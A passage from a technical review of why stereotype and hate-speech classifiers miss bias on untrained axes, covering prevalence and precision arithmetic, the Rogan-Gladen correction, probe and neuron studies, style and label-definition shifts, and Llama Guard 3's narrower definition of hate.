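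The vocabulary of the posts suggests that a classifier misses bias on new axes because the words typical of hate differ by target. Among the words most typical of hate against Muslims and Arabs are "terrorist" and "bomb". For Jews they include "oven" and "gas", and for LGBTQ+ people "bathroom". Learning the first pair teaches a classifier nothing about the others. Most of the remaining typical words are names for the groups themselves, many of them slurs, and learning these doesn't help a classifier detect hate against other groups either.

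The experiment has some weaknesses. The training sets range from 1,816 texts for Christians to 27,960 for women, though Yoder and colleagues doubt that size explains much, because classifiers trained on small corpora still did well on other groups from the same axis. They also repeated some scarce hateful posts up to twice. If they did this before splitting the data, the same post may be in both the training and test sets, which would inflate scores when a classifier is tested on the group it was trained on. But a post attacking Chinese women went into the corpora for both women and Asian people, which would make transfer look slightly better than it is.

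A larger limitation is that the harmless texts in each corpus mention either no target group or the same group as the hateful texts. The race classifier, for example, never saw sexist posts labelled "not hateful". The experiment therefore measures the effect of having no examples of another kind of bias, but not the effect of having mislabelled ones, which could be larger.

### Tests with larger models

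DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, and a larger model might have learned enough about prejudice in general to detect bias on axes it was not trained on. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) partly test this in *FairSteer* with Llama 2 13B, which has about 200 times as many parameters. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, to classify the answer at the end of a BBQ question as stereotyped or unbiased. They trained one probe for each of BBQ's nine axes and two combined categories, and tested every probe on all eleven.

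Each probe was right more than 90% of the time on its own category and less than 80% on the others. A probe trained on all the categories exceeded 90% on every one. All the questions come from one benchmark and share a format, so a change of style cannot explain the drop in accuracy. The drop looks smaller than DistilBERT's, but accuracy and F1 are not directly comparable, and judging answers to multiple-choice questions is a narrower task than judging free text.

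Attacks on some groups are also harder to detect for reasons unrelated to which axes a classifier was trained on. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models as hate speech detectors, using only a prompt. Their average score was 0.69 for attacks on LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for attacks on women. All eight had their best AUC on LGBTQ+ or Christian targets and their worst on women or Black people. Nobody had fine-tuned these models for the task on a list of axes, so a missing axis cannot explain the differences. A low score on an axis is therefore weak evidence that the axis was missing from training, unless a classifier trained on it does much better on the same texts. Yoder and colleagues and Li and colleagues both make that comparison.

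### The opposite failure: the identity word as a shortcut

Classifiers can also flag harmless text about a group that the training data do cover. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, nearly all mentions of Jewish people are labelled toxic, so a classifier trained on it can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. A classifier that relies on such words will also miss bias on axes that the training data do not cover.

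For example, a toy classifier starts with a score of −2.5. It adds 2.0 if the text names a group that was common in the biased training texts and 1.0 if the text makes a sweeping negative claim, then converts the total to a probability.

| Text | Sum | Probability of bias |
|---|---|---|
| "Muslims are all lazy" | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| "My Muslim neighbour bakes bread" | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "Pensioners are all lazy" | −1.5 | 0.18 |

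With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the first two texts correctly but misses the third, because pensioners were not among the groups in its training data. If the threshold is lowered to 0.3 to catch more bias, the classifier wrongly flags the text about the neighbour who bakes bread and still misses the insult to pensioners.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a replication of HateBench, a test of hate speech detectors on machine-written text. The detector Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and 508 harmless ones, so only about 15% of its flags were right. One of the harmless texts begins "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight". All but one of the other detectors had the same problem. Becker and colleagues suspect that the word "gay" itself is responsible, because people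 have long used it as an insult online.

The original HateBench results had no such pattern, and Becker and colleagues attributed the difference to their own thresholds, which they had chosen to maximise F1 on the whole dataset. This explanation is consistent with a shortcut. Each detector applied one threshold to every group, so if the false alarms were concentrated on gay people, harmless texts about them must have scored higher than harmless texts about others. The threshold determines whether those higher scores become false alarms. The counts need some caution because they add up to 595 flagged texts, but the replication's procedure generates at most 486 texts per group. Some may come from the human-written comments that Becker and colleagues also tested.

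### Do different axes share one signal inside a language model?

Several studies of the internals of language models suggest that what a classifier learns about racism could help it recognise ageism, contrary to the assumption so far that it is of little use. If a model represents bias in general, a classifier built on it might learn that representation from a few axes and apply it to the rest.

Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*. They asked language models simple questions, such as whether it is racial bias to believe that one race is better at solving problems. They then found the neurons (individual units in the network) that contributed most to the right answers, and amplified those neurons while the models did other tasks. The table gives the results for Llama 3.2 3B on part of StereoSet. The score reaches 1 when a model prefers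 sensible sentences to nonsense and favours stereotypes no more often than their opposites.

| Questions used to find the neurons | Score on gender | Score on race | Score on religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.700 | 0.749 | 0.620 |
| Gender | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.688 |
| Race | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| Religion | 0.835 | 0.783 | 0.684 |

Neurons found with questions about one axis improved the scores on the other two. The race neurons did slightly better on gender than the gender neurons did. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) similarly reports that teaching Llama 3.1 8B to correct its gender bias also reduced its bias on axes it was not trained on.

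Both results are about making a model behave better, and unrelated interference can sometimes do that too. *CogBias* (2026) tried to reduce cognitive biases (errors of judgement unrelated to social groups) by adding a learned direction to a model's activations. Directions at right angles to the learned one worked about as well, in both models and for all four families of bias. Pan and colleagues checked for this by amplifying the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which helped much less. But their questions were identical across axes except for the axis name, so some of the shared neurons may have more to do with that type of question than with bias.

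A shared format also makes another finding hard to interpret. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of several models to sort prompts into ten types, including gender bias and race bias. On Mistral 7B, it recognised every gender prompt but only 1% of the race prompts. Kim and Han conclude that the two kinds of bias occupy one shared region. However, only the gender and race prompts came from BBQ, so the classifier may simply have learned what a BBQ question looks like. Steering also gave no sign that pushing activations one way increases bias and pushing them the other way reduces it. Without steering, Mistral gave an answer other than "undetermined" to 25% of the race questions. Pushing its activations strongly along the race direction raised this to 44%, and so did pushing them the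 opposite way.

For each of seven axes, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found the 500 neurons that contributed most to a model's preference for stereotyped answers, then counted how many each pair of axes shared. The overlap ranged from 11.4% to 80.8%. Chance would give well under 1%, since these models have hundreds of thousands of such neurons, but some of the overlap may come from the fill-in-the-blank prompt, which was again the same for all the axes. The overlap also varied a great deal by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, disability shared an average of only 14% of its neurons with each other axis, compared with 39% for social class. In Gemma 3 4B, disability shared 50%, and gender had the lowest figure, 37%. A developer therefore could not assume that a signal learned from some axes would extend to disability in every model.

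Even a strong internal signal may reflect an attribute such as gender rather than bias. Hai and Li (2026) point out in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that researchers usually test bias probes on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Probes separate these almost perfectly, with an AUC near 1, but they are detecting gender, since neither sentence is biased. The AUC also falls when some texts have no such marker. If a share α of the texts have a marker that the probe reads perfectly, it has to guess which of two texts to rank higher only when neither has one, so the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − α)²/2. This limit is 1 when all texts have a marker, 0.755 when 30% do and 0.595 when 10% do. In Hai and Li's tests on texts with few markers, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.75.

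Li and colleagues' work on Llama 2 13B is the most useful for weighing these findings because it has evidence for both sides from one model and one benchmark. They also computed a direction for each category by averaging the difference in activations between biased and unbiased answers. These directions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.90 for every pair. The categories therefore shared some signal, but probes trained on a single category still lost at least 10 points on the others.

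One reason may be that the shared signal reflects whether an answer names a person, rather than bias specifically. In the questions that Li and colleagues used for the directions, the unbiased answer on every axis is some version of "not enough information" and the biased answer names a person. The other reason is that training rewards a probe for using anything that separates biased from unbiased answers in its own category, whether or not it works elsewhere. Even if the model contains a general signal, the probe can still put much of its weight on features that are useful only for age or only for religion, because no training example penalises it for doing so.

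## How does the share of biased text change the results?

A missing axis lowers a classifier's recall. The effect on users also depends on prevalence, the share of texts that are biased, which is much higher in most benchmarks than in ordinary text. Most of a classifier's flags can therefore be correct on a benchmark and wrong on ordinary text, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same.

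### Precision at different prevalences

Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Of all texts, a share rπ is biased and gets a flag, and a share f(1 − π) is unbiased and gets one anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, DeBERTa-v2-XL trained with class weights had the highest yes/no F1. Its recall was 0.953 and its false positive rate was 0.225 on a collection in which about 70% of the texts are biased. The table applies these rates to collections with smaller shares of biased text.

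| Prevalence | Share of texts flagged | Precision | F1 on the biased class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.5% | 91% | 0.93 | 90% |
| 20% | 37.1% | 51% | 0.67 | 81% |
| 5% | 26.1% | 18% | 0.31 | 78% |
| 1% | 23.2% | 4% | 0.08 | 78% |

If 1% of texts were biased, a moderator would read about 24 flagged texts to find one biased text. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 4.1% to 4.3%. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 22.5% to just under 1%.

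The same arithmetic applies to content moderation. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore tune their prompts to minimise false positives, as long as recall stays acceptable.

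The table probably understates precision on random web text. The unbiased texts in a bias benchmark mostly mention a social group, which makes them easy to mistake for biased ones, whereas most web pages mention none. If 10% of unbiased web texts mention a group, and the classifier wrongly flags 22.5% of those (the benchmark's rate) and 1% of the rest, the overall false positive rate is about 3%. Precision at 1% prevalence is then about 23%, much better than the table's 4%, though about three in four flags are still wrong.

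### Counting flags to measure bias

Auditors often run a classifier over a collection and report the share of texts it flags. At the rates above, the classifier would flag 22.5% of texts in a collection with no biased texts, 26% if 5% were biased, and 30% if 10% were biased.

Epidemiologists have long had a correction for this problem, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for screening tests in 1978. If p is the share of texts flagged, then p = rπ + f(1 − π), and solving for π gives:

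π = (p − f) / (r − f)

For the collection with 26.1% flagged, this is (0.261 − 0.225) / (0.953 − 0.225), or 5%, which is correct. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a similar correction to 2,977 British police incident logs, using error rates from human review. The correction lowered the estimated share of logs with signs of substance misuse from 12.8% to 5.0% (95% interval: 3.7% to 6.5%).

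The correction works only if r and f are still right for the new texts. Suppose recall drops to 0.65 because many of the biased texts fall on axes missing from the training data. The classifier then flags 24.6% of a collection that is 5% biased, and the formula with the old recall gives an estimate of 2.9%. If two collections had the same share of biased text, the one whose kinds of bias were less well covered by the training data would appear less biased, and the correction would make that wrong estimate look more precise than it is.

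Changes in the false positive rate distort the estimate even more. If recall stays at 0.953 but the false positive rate on the new texts is 0.20 instead of 0.225, the formula returns 1.7% instead of 5%. At a rate of 0.25, it returns 8.3%. A 2.5-point shift in this rate changes the estimate more than a 30-point loss of recall because 95% of the texts are unbiased. Even without a shift, Majumdar and colleagues' margin of error of 1.1 points on the false positive rate adds about 1.4 points of uncertainty to the estimate in either direction.

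No correction can account for bias that never triggers a flag. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an LLM judge that caught only about a fifth of the problems in conversations with transaction agents, and concludes that the true rate cannot be inferred from a flag rate near zero. Likewise, an auditor cannot infer that age bias is absent because a classifier that was never trained on it found none.

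The safest remedy is to label a random sample of the new collection and measure both rates there. Recall is harder to measure because only the truly positive texts in the sample count towards it, as the formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) show. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 labelled texts include about ten of these. Dobi and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling risky and widely seen content more often, then weighting each item to correct for the oversampling.

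### The audit of 16 language models

King and colleagues used flag counts to compare 16 language models. They took 35 stereotyping sentences from their test data and removed the stereotyping words, leaving prompts such as "The software developer turned out". They had each model complete each prompt 30 times and used the ALBERT-V2 classifier trained on all their data to judge each model's 1,050 responses. The share flagged ranged from about 35% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 58% for Llama 3 70B. King and colleagues concluded that Llama models produce the most stereotypes and Claude models the fewest.

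These percentages are raw counts. Correcting them would require the classifier's recall and false positive rate, neither of which King and colleagues report. Many combinations of the two would produce its macro-F1 of 81.5. One is a recall of 0.75 with a false positive rate of 0.12, which would change the range from 35–58% to 37–73%. Another is a recall of 0.85 with a false positive rate of 0.185, which would change it to 25–59%. The true levels are therefore uncertain by more than ten points, even if the classifier works as well on these responses as on its own test data.

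The ranking of the models is more reliable than the measured shares of biased text. If the classifier makes errors at the same rates on every model's text, the correction keeps the order and widens the gaps. But models phrase things differently, and the rate of false alarms can depend on the phrasing. King and colleagues print most of the models' responses to the prompt "The laotian immigrant came to the u.s. on a". All three Llama models ended it with "visa", and the classifier flagged all three responses as stereotypes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended it with "student visa", which the classifier did not flag. Neither ending seems to contain a stereotype. If a model gave the flagged ending in all 30 runs, this prompt alone would add 2.9 points to its total. One prompt cannot explain a gap of 23 points, but with only 35 prompts, a handful of such cases would matter.

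*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a comparison can go wrong. In one test, an LLM judge, Mistral Large, graded answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan-Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers, so the shared rates were wrong for both models. With separate rates for each model, the correction no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

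Biology was a severe case because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. In mathematics, the judge was better and the two models were nearly tied, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. For the stereotype audit, someone should therefore label a sample of responses from each model before drawing strong conclusions from the smaller gaps between models.

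### Why accuracy and F1 do not carry over between test sets

In the first table, the same classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 78% as the share of biased texts drops, while the accuracy of a classifier that never flags anything would rise from 30% to 99%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of biased texts in the test set.

In Fan and colleagues' comparison of detectors, OpenAI's Moderation API scored 60.85% on ToxiGen and 25.50% on Implicit Toxicity. Its rate of wrong positive predictions was 0.10% on both. Whether that rate is a share of all texts, of unbiased texts or of flagged texts, false alarms are at most 0.1% of the texts in Implicit Toxicity. Nearly all the errors must then be toxic texts that the API missed. These make up at least 74% of the dataset, so flagging every text would have scored at least 74%.

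The API may have done no worse on Implicit Toxicity than on ToxiGen. A recall of 20% on both datasets would produce both accuracies if 49% of the ToxiGen texts and 93% of the Implicit Toxicity texts were toxic. Those shares are hypothetical, but they show that accuracy can fall by 35 points with no loss of recall.

F1 has a similar weakness. Majumdar and colleagues' scores imply that about 74% of their test texts are biased, so a rule that ignores the text and flags everything would earn an F1 of 0.85. Four general language models that they prompted without examples scored between 0.82 and 0.84, which seems respectable but is slightly worse than that rule.

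The false positive rate, recall and AUC do not change when only the share of biased text changes, but they can change if the texts themselves are different.

### Hate speech on one day of Twitter

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough test at natural prevalence. They took all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022 and randomly sampled 20,000 for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. The share of hateful tweets averaged 0.7% and ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

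The share of hateful text varies widely between public datasets. In *Empirical Evaluation of Public Hatespeech Datasets*, Jaf and Barakat (2024) reduced the labels of several datasets to hateful or not hateful. The hateful share was 8.5% in a collection from the social network Gab and 73.4% in one from YouTube and Facebook.

Tonneau and colleagues tested public hate speech classifiers, Perspective API and two language models with 8 billion parameters. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The mean was 87.2% on HateCheck (a suite of tests for known weaknesses of hate speech detectors), 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

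Part of this fall occurs because average precision depends on the share of tweets that are hateful. A random ranking scores about 0.7% when 0.7% of the tweets are hateful, so 9.4% is well above chance. But that share cannot explain the whole fall, because the best detector scored higher on Nigerian tweets (30.9%), of which 0.3% were hateful, than on American tweets (12.3%), of which 0.5% were.

Two other findings help explain the low scores:

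- Offensive tweets that attacked no group were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, and they filled about a third of the 50 highest-scoring places in each sample. The harmless texts had changed along with the prevalence, so this was not pure label shift.
- The targets differed. Political groups were the target of up to 66% of the hate (in German), but academic datasets mostly neglect them. Hate against political groups was over-represented among the tweets that the best detectors missed in 10 of the 12 samples.

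Tonneau and colleagues also compared the targets in each language's or country's academic datasets with the targets in its tweets. The best detector did better where the two matched more closely, with a correlation of 0.76. The amount of labelled data had no significant relation to how well it did. These results are some of the best evidence from real traffic that coverage matters, but they are based on 12 samples, the smallest with only 31 hateful tweets.

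To catch more than 80% of hateful tweets, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which for English meant 5.1 million a day. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful, they would read about 18 tweets for each hateful one they found. If they reviewed only 1% of all tweets, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hateful ones in most samples. These figures are for detectors available in August 2024, and the larger models of 2026 may do better.

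Toxic comments are more common than hateful ones. Wu and Resnick (2024) estimated in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that toxic comments made up 12.9% of comments on news topics on YouTube in 2022, 9.4% on Twitter and 7.8% on Reddit. For a stereotype classifier, the share of biased text might fall in this range or below it, depending on how broadly its users define bias. If 13% of the text were biased, the DeBERTa classifier's precision would be about 39%.

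### Does a larger share of abusive posts in training help?

Hate speech researchers have disagreed about whether a larger share of abusive posts in the training data helps a classifier transfer to other datasets. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) review the dispute in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. Swamy and colleagues (2019) tested BERT across four datasets and argued that a larger share helps it transfer to dissimilar data. Two studies from 2018 also support this view. But Wiegand and colleagues (2019) found that the training sets that transferred best had the fewest abusive posts. They attributed the better transfer to a high share of explicit abuse among those posts and to sampling that relied less on particular topics or search words.

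Both sides compared whole datasets, which differ in size, source, definitions and targets as well as in the share of biased text, so neither isolated the effect of that share. Yin and Zubiaga judge the findings too inconsistent to say which properties make a dataset transfer well.

The measure of success may also have misled both sides. A classifier trained on mostly abusive posts tends to flag more texts, which at a fixed threshold raises its F1 on a test set full of abuse, even if it ranks texts no better. A fairer experiment would draw training sets of equal size from one source, vary only the share of abusive posts, and compare AUC on other datasets. Until someone does that, the argument about sampling seems stronger to me than the one about ratios, because a developer can correct a poor ratio with class weights or a new threshold, but cannot recover kinds of abuse that the search words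 missed.

### When thresholds and class weights need no new labels

Under pure label shift, a developer can adapt a classifier to a new prevalence without new labels. The Rogan-Gladen formula estimates the new prevalence from the flags on unlabelled text. The developer then converts each predicted probability to odds and multiplies them by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones. If prevalence falls from 70% to 5%, this divides the odds by about 44. A text is then more likely biased than not only if its original predicted probability was above 0.978, rather than 0.5. The developer could also retrain the classifier with each unbiased text weighted 44 times as heavily as each biased one, which should have much the same effect.

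This works only if the classifier's outputs are accurate probabilities at the old prevalence. Wu and Resnick warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident, which matters a great deal near 0.978. Class weights chosen for a benchmark also distort the probabilities and can be a poor choice for other data. When Majumdar and colleagues added weights to GPT-2-large, recall rose from 0.890 to 0.971 and the false positive rate from 0.295 to 0.550. F1 on the benchmark rose slightly, from 0.894 to 0.898. At 5% prevalence, the same changes in recall and false positive rate would lower F1 from 0.24 to 0.16.

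If the texts have changed in other ways, the developer needs new labels. Wu and Resnick explain that every estimate of prevalence depends on something staying stable between the old data and the new. The Rogan-Gladen correction requires recall and the false positive rate to stay the same, as they do under label shift. Another common method requires a flagged text to be as likely to be biased in the new data as in the old, which can hold under some kinds of covariate shift.

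The choice of assumption matters a lot when the classifier is weak or the shift is large. For example, the DeBERTa classifier flagged 26.1% of the new texts. If its recall and false positive rate are the same as on the benchmark, 5% of the new texts are biased. On the benchmark, 91% of flagged texts and 12% of unflagged texts were biased. If those shares are the same for the new texts instead, 33% are biased. We can't tell from the flags which estimate is right, because both are calculated from the same flags.

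Unlabelled text can sometimes rule out label shift. If the classifier flags only 10% of a new collection, less than its old false positive rate of 22.5%, the correction returns a negative prevalence, so at least one of the old rates must be wrong. A missing axis can't be detected this way, because it lowers the number of flags just as a less biased collection would. Telling the two apart requires labels on the new texts, including some that the classifier did not flag.

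## How much of the loss comes from style and definitions?

A new test set usually differs from the training data in its authors, writing style and annotation instructions, as well as in any axes it adds. A lower score on it therefore doesn't show that a missing axis caused the drop. Losses can be just as large between datasets that cover almost the same axes.

In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, Muhamad and Sari (2026) fine-tuned BERT on two such datasets, the Implicit Hate Corpus (a collection of tweets) and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. The two datasets share seven of the nine axes in Majumdar and colleagues' scheme. The Implicit Hate Corpus lacks physical appearance, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus lacks socioeconomic status. The scores are macro-F1.

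| Training data | Tested on Implicit Hate Corpus | Tested on Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 77.7 | 56.9 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 59.7 | 83.7 |

The transferred classifiers score 18 and 27 points lower than a classifier trained on the target dataset. King and colleagues' language models lost between 12 and 23 points even though hardly any axes were missing. Some of the loss comes from prevalence, since 53% of the posts in the second dataset count as hateful but only 29% of the tweets do. The mix of targets also differs, even where the axes have the same names. The main other possible causes are differences in style and definitions.

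A stronger model helps only somewhat. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that larger models transfer better, but an instruction-tuned language model trained on the tweets still scored only 64.0 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus.

### Explicit and implicit wording

Explicit hate speech uses slurs or open hostility, while implicit hate speech relies on sarcasm, stereotypes or coded language. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on one kind and tested them on the other within the same dataset, so the source and the annotation rules stayed the same. The table gives BERT's precision and recall.

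| Dataset | Explicit to implicit | Implicit to explicit |
|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 0.69, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.49 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.37, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.77 |
| AbuseEval | 0.14, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.44 |
| DynaHate | 0.68, 0.87 | 0.92, 0.88 |

After training on implicit hate, BERT missed more than half of the explicit hate in two of the datasets. When it was trained on explicit hate and tested on implicit hate, it mostly flagged too much. On AbuseEval it caught all the implicit hate, but only 14% of its flags were right. Implicit hate makes up about 14% of that dataset once the explicit hate is removed, so BERT probably flagged every text. Three other standard language models had exactly the same scores there, so the training set-up may be at fault as well as the change of style.

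In a second experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 rewrote 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets in an implicit style, with instructions to keep the intent and the target group. Human reviewers kept the 375 versions that preserved the meaning. Classifiers trained only on explicit hate scored between 0.55 and 0.76 in macro-F1 on these versions. The best was the researchers' own method, which trains a classifier to give the same label when the style part of its internal representation changes. This experiment is easier to interpret than the first because each new version attacks the same group as the original, so missing axes can explain little of the loss. However, the test also involved a change from human to machine writing.

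### Constructed sentences and machine-written text

Benchmark sentences are short. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) found that gender sentences average 8 words in StereoSet and 12 in CrowS-Pairs. In a sentence that short, almost every word names the group or states the claim about it. In a news article, a classifier has to find the same claim among many harmless sentences. Görge and colleagues' test on web text included this change, but it also changed the source and the labelling rule, so it can't isolate the effect of sentence style.

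For machine-written text, *PersonaHate* compares four detectors on HateBenchSet, which language models wrote, and on three collections that people wrote. The scores are F1.

| Test data | Written by | Llama Guard 3 | Cardiff-RoBERTa | LFTW-RoBERTa | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBenchSet | Language models | 85.3 | 82.7 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| HateXplain | People | 79.9 | 71.7 | 72.4 | 63.5 |
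| Davidson | People | 75.8 | 90.8 | 82.3 | 73.6 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | People | 55.5 | 68.8 | 66.7 | 71.8 |

Whether a person or a machine wrote the text cannot account for the differences in performance. Llama Guard 3 loses 30 points between the machine-written HateBenchSet and the human-written Measuring Hate Speech, but only 5 points on HateXplain, which is also human-written. Two of the other detectors do better on Davidson's human-written tweets than on HateBenchSet. A difference in definition may matter more. Measuring Hate Speech gives each comment a severity score on a continuous scale, so anyone who uses it as a yes/no test has to choose the score at which a comment becomes hateful.

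### Conflicting labels

A dataset's definition of hate can also depend on style. Some datasets of implicit hate put explicitly harmful posts in the negative class. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) points out that when a general detector correctly flags such a post, the flag counts as a false positive.

Conflicts like this are common because most researchers invent their own labels and some never define them, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025). Pooling datasets hides these differences without removing them. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) merges hateful, offensive and abusive posts from sixteen datasets into one class, and warns that this may inflate recall on datasets whose original positive class was broader.

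Majumdar and colleagues had to settle which axis some target groups belong to before they could combine their twelve datasets.

| Target | Possible axes | Their rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arabs | Race in StereoSet, religion in RedditBias | Race |
| Jewish people | Race, religion | Both |
| Transgender people | Gender, sexual orientation | Gender |
| Chinese or Mexican people | Nationality, race | Nationality |
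| Pregnant people | Gender, physical appearance | Gender |

Suppose a classifier trained on StereoSet's original labels flags an insult to Arabs as racial bias. RedditBias labels such insults as religious bias, so under its labels the classifier has made two errors, a false alarm on race and a miss on religion, even though its yes/no verdict is correct. Scores for individual axes can therefore fall even if the classifier detects just as much bias as before. The conflict also makes it unclear which examples a missing axis covers. If a developer leaves religion out of the training data, insults to Arabs are removed under RedditBias's labels but not under StereoSet's.

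These rules determine which axis a biased text belongs to, but not whether a text is biased. For ToxiGen, Majumdar and colleagues counted a sentence as biased if annotators rated its harm at 4 or 5 out of 5. A different threshold would have changed the labels of borderline sentences.

### Stereotypes and the people they are applied to

*Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) argues that earlier work confused stereotypes with stereotypical bias. It defines a stereotype as a widely accepted overgeneralisation about a whole group, such as "Software developers are nerdy". Stereotypical bias means using such a belief to judge particular people. For example, one StereoSet item introduces a Hispanic professor and adds that he came to the country illegally. StereoSet labels this a stereotype, but under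 the stricter definition it is stereotypical bias.

Shejole and Bhattacharyya's dataset, StereoDetect, turns material from StereoSet and WinoQueer into claims about whole groups. It has a separate label for bias and adds neutral sentences, many of which name a group. When they ran King and colleagues' pooled ALBERT-V2 classifier on the 1,850 test sentences, it had a macro-F1 of 0.63 and an F1 of 0.50 on stereotypes. Those scores imply that it found about 293 of the 376 stereotypes (78%) and wrongly flagged about 514 of the other 1,474 sentences (35%). False alarms were also its main failure on Görge and colleagues' web text.

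Missing axes can explain little of the loss, because the classifier's training data also drew on StereoSet and WinoQueer. The new definition could explain a good deal. The test set labels 372 sentences "bias", and many of these would be stereotypes under the definition used in the classifier's training data. But even if the classifier flagged all 372, at least 142 of its false alarms would be on neutral sentences or anti-stereotypes (claims that go against a stereotype). Shejole and Bhattacharyya also found that the classifier labels "Humans eat food" a stereotype, which is wrong under any definition.

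Under their definition, whether an overgeneralisation is a stereotype depends on what a society believes about the group, so they argue that a classifier should abstain on groups missing from its training data. Yet their classifier, a fine-tuned Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, correctly labelled "Asians are good at math" a stereotype although its fine-tuning data did not include Asians, presumably because the stereotype appeared in its pretraining data. This is only one example, but it suggests that missing groups limit large models less.

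### Two datasets can cover different parts of one axis

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar investigated why StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs rank language models differently by gender bias. They scored about 20 versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on the gender sentences of both datasets, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.33. Correcting flawed sentences raised the correlation to 0.45.

They then sorted the sentences into four kinds of gender stereotype: personality traits, attitudes and beliefs, roles and behaviours, and physical characteristics. Roles and behaviours, such as who should wash the dishes, made up 54% of the CrowS-Pairs sentences but only 22% of StereoSet's. When they gave all four kinds equal weight, the correlation rose to 0.67. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Balancing the kinds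 can't fully solve the problem either, because the correlation was only 0.30 on roles and behaviours alone.

This experiment measured bias in language models, but developers also train bias classifiers on the same sentences. Although StereoSet covers gender, few of its sentences are about who does the housework. A classifier trained on it may miss bias in such sentences for much the same reason that it would miss bias on an axis absent from its training data.

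### Llama Guard 3

The guard model Llama Guard 3 is the clearest case of a model that covers an axis but defines it differently. Majumdar and colleagues prompted it with their nine axes and ten labelled examples similar to the text being classified. The table compares its yes/no F1 with that of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger general model.

| Dataset | Content | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
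| HateXplain | Hate and toxicity | 90 | 92 |
| ToxiGen | Hate and toxicity | 84 | 82 |
| RedditBias | Stereotypes | 67 | 80 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 50 | 95 |
| StereoSet | Stereotypes | 36 | 76 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes | 17 | 74 |
| BEC-Pro | Gender and occupation | 0 | 92 |

In this scheme, StereoSet covers gender, race, nationality and religion. HateXplain also covers all four, so a missing axis cannot explain the fall from 90 to 36. BEC-Pro covers only gender. Llama Guard 3's F1 of 0 on BEC-Pro means that it correctly flagged none of the biased sentences, and a change in prevalence could not cause that.

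Llama Guard 3's definition of hate explains why it does not flag sentences that link women with typically female occupations. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page describes the category as responses that "demean or dehumanize people" because of characteristics that include sex and gender identity, and these sentences do neither. Leaving them unflagged is correct under that definition but an error under the one used by Majumdar and colleagues, whose prompt lists stereotypes about "gender professions" as bias. The prompt and the ten examples did not override what the model had learned in training.

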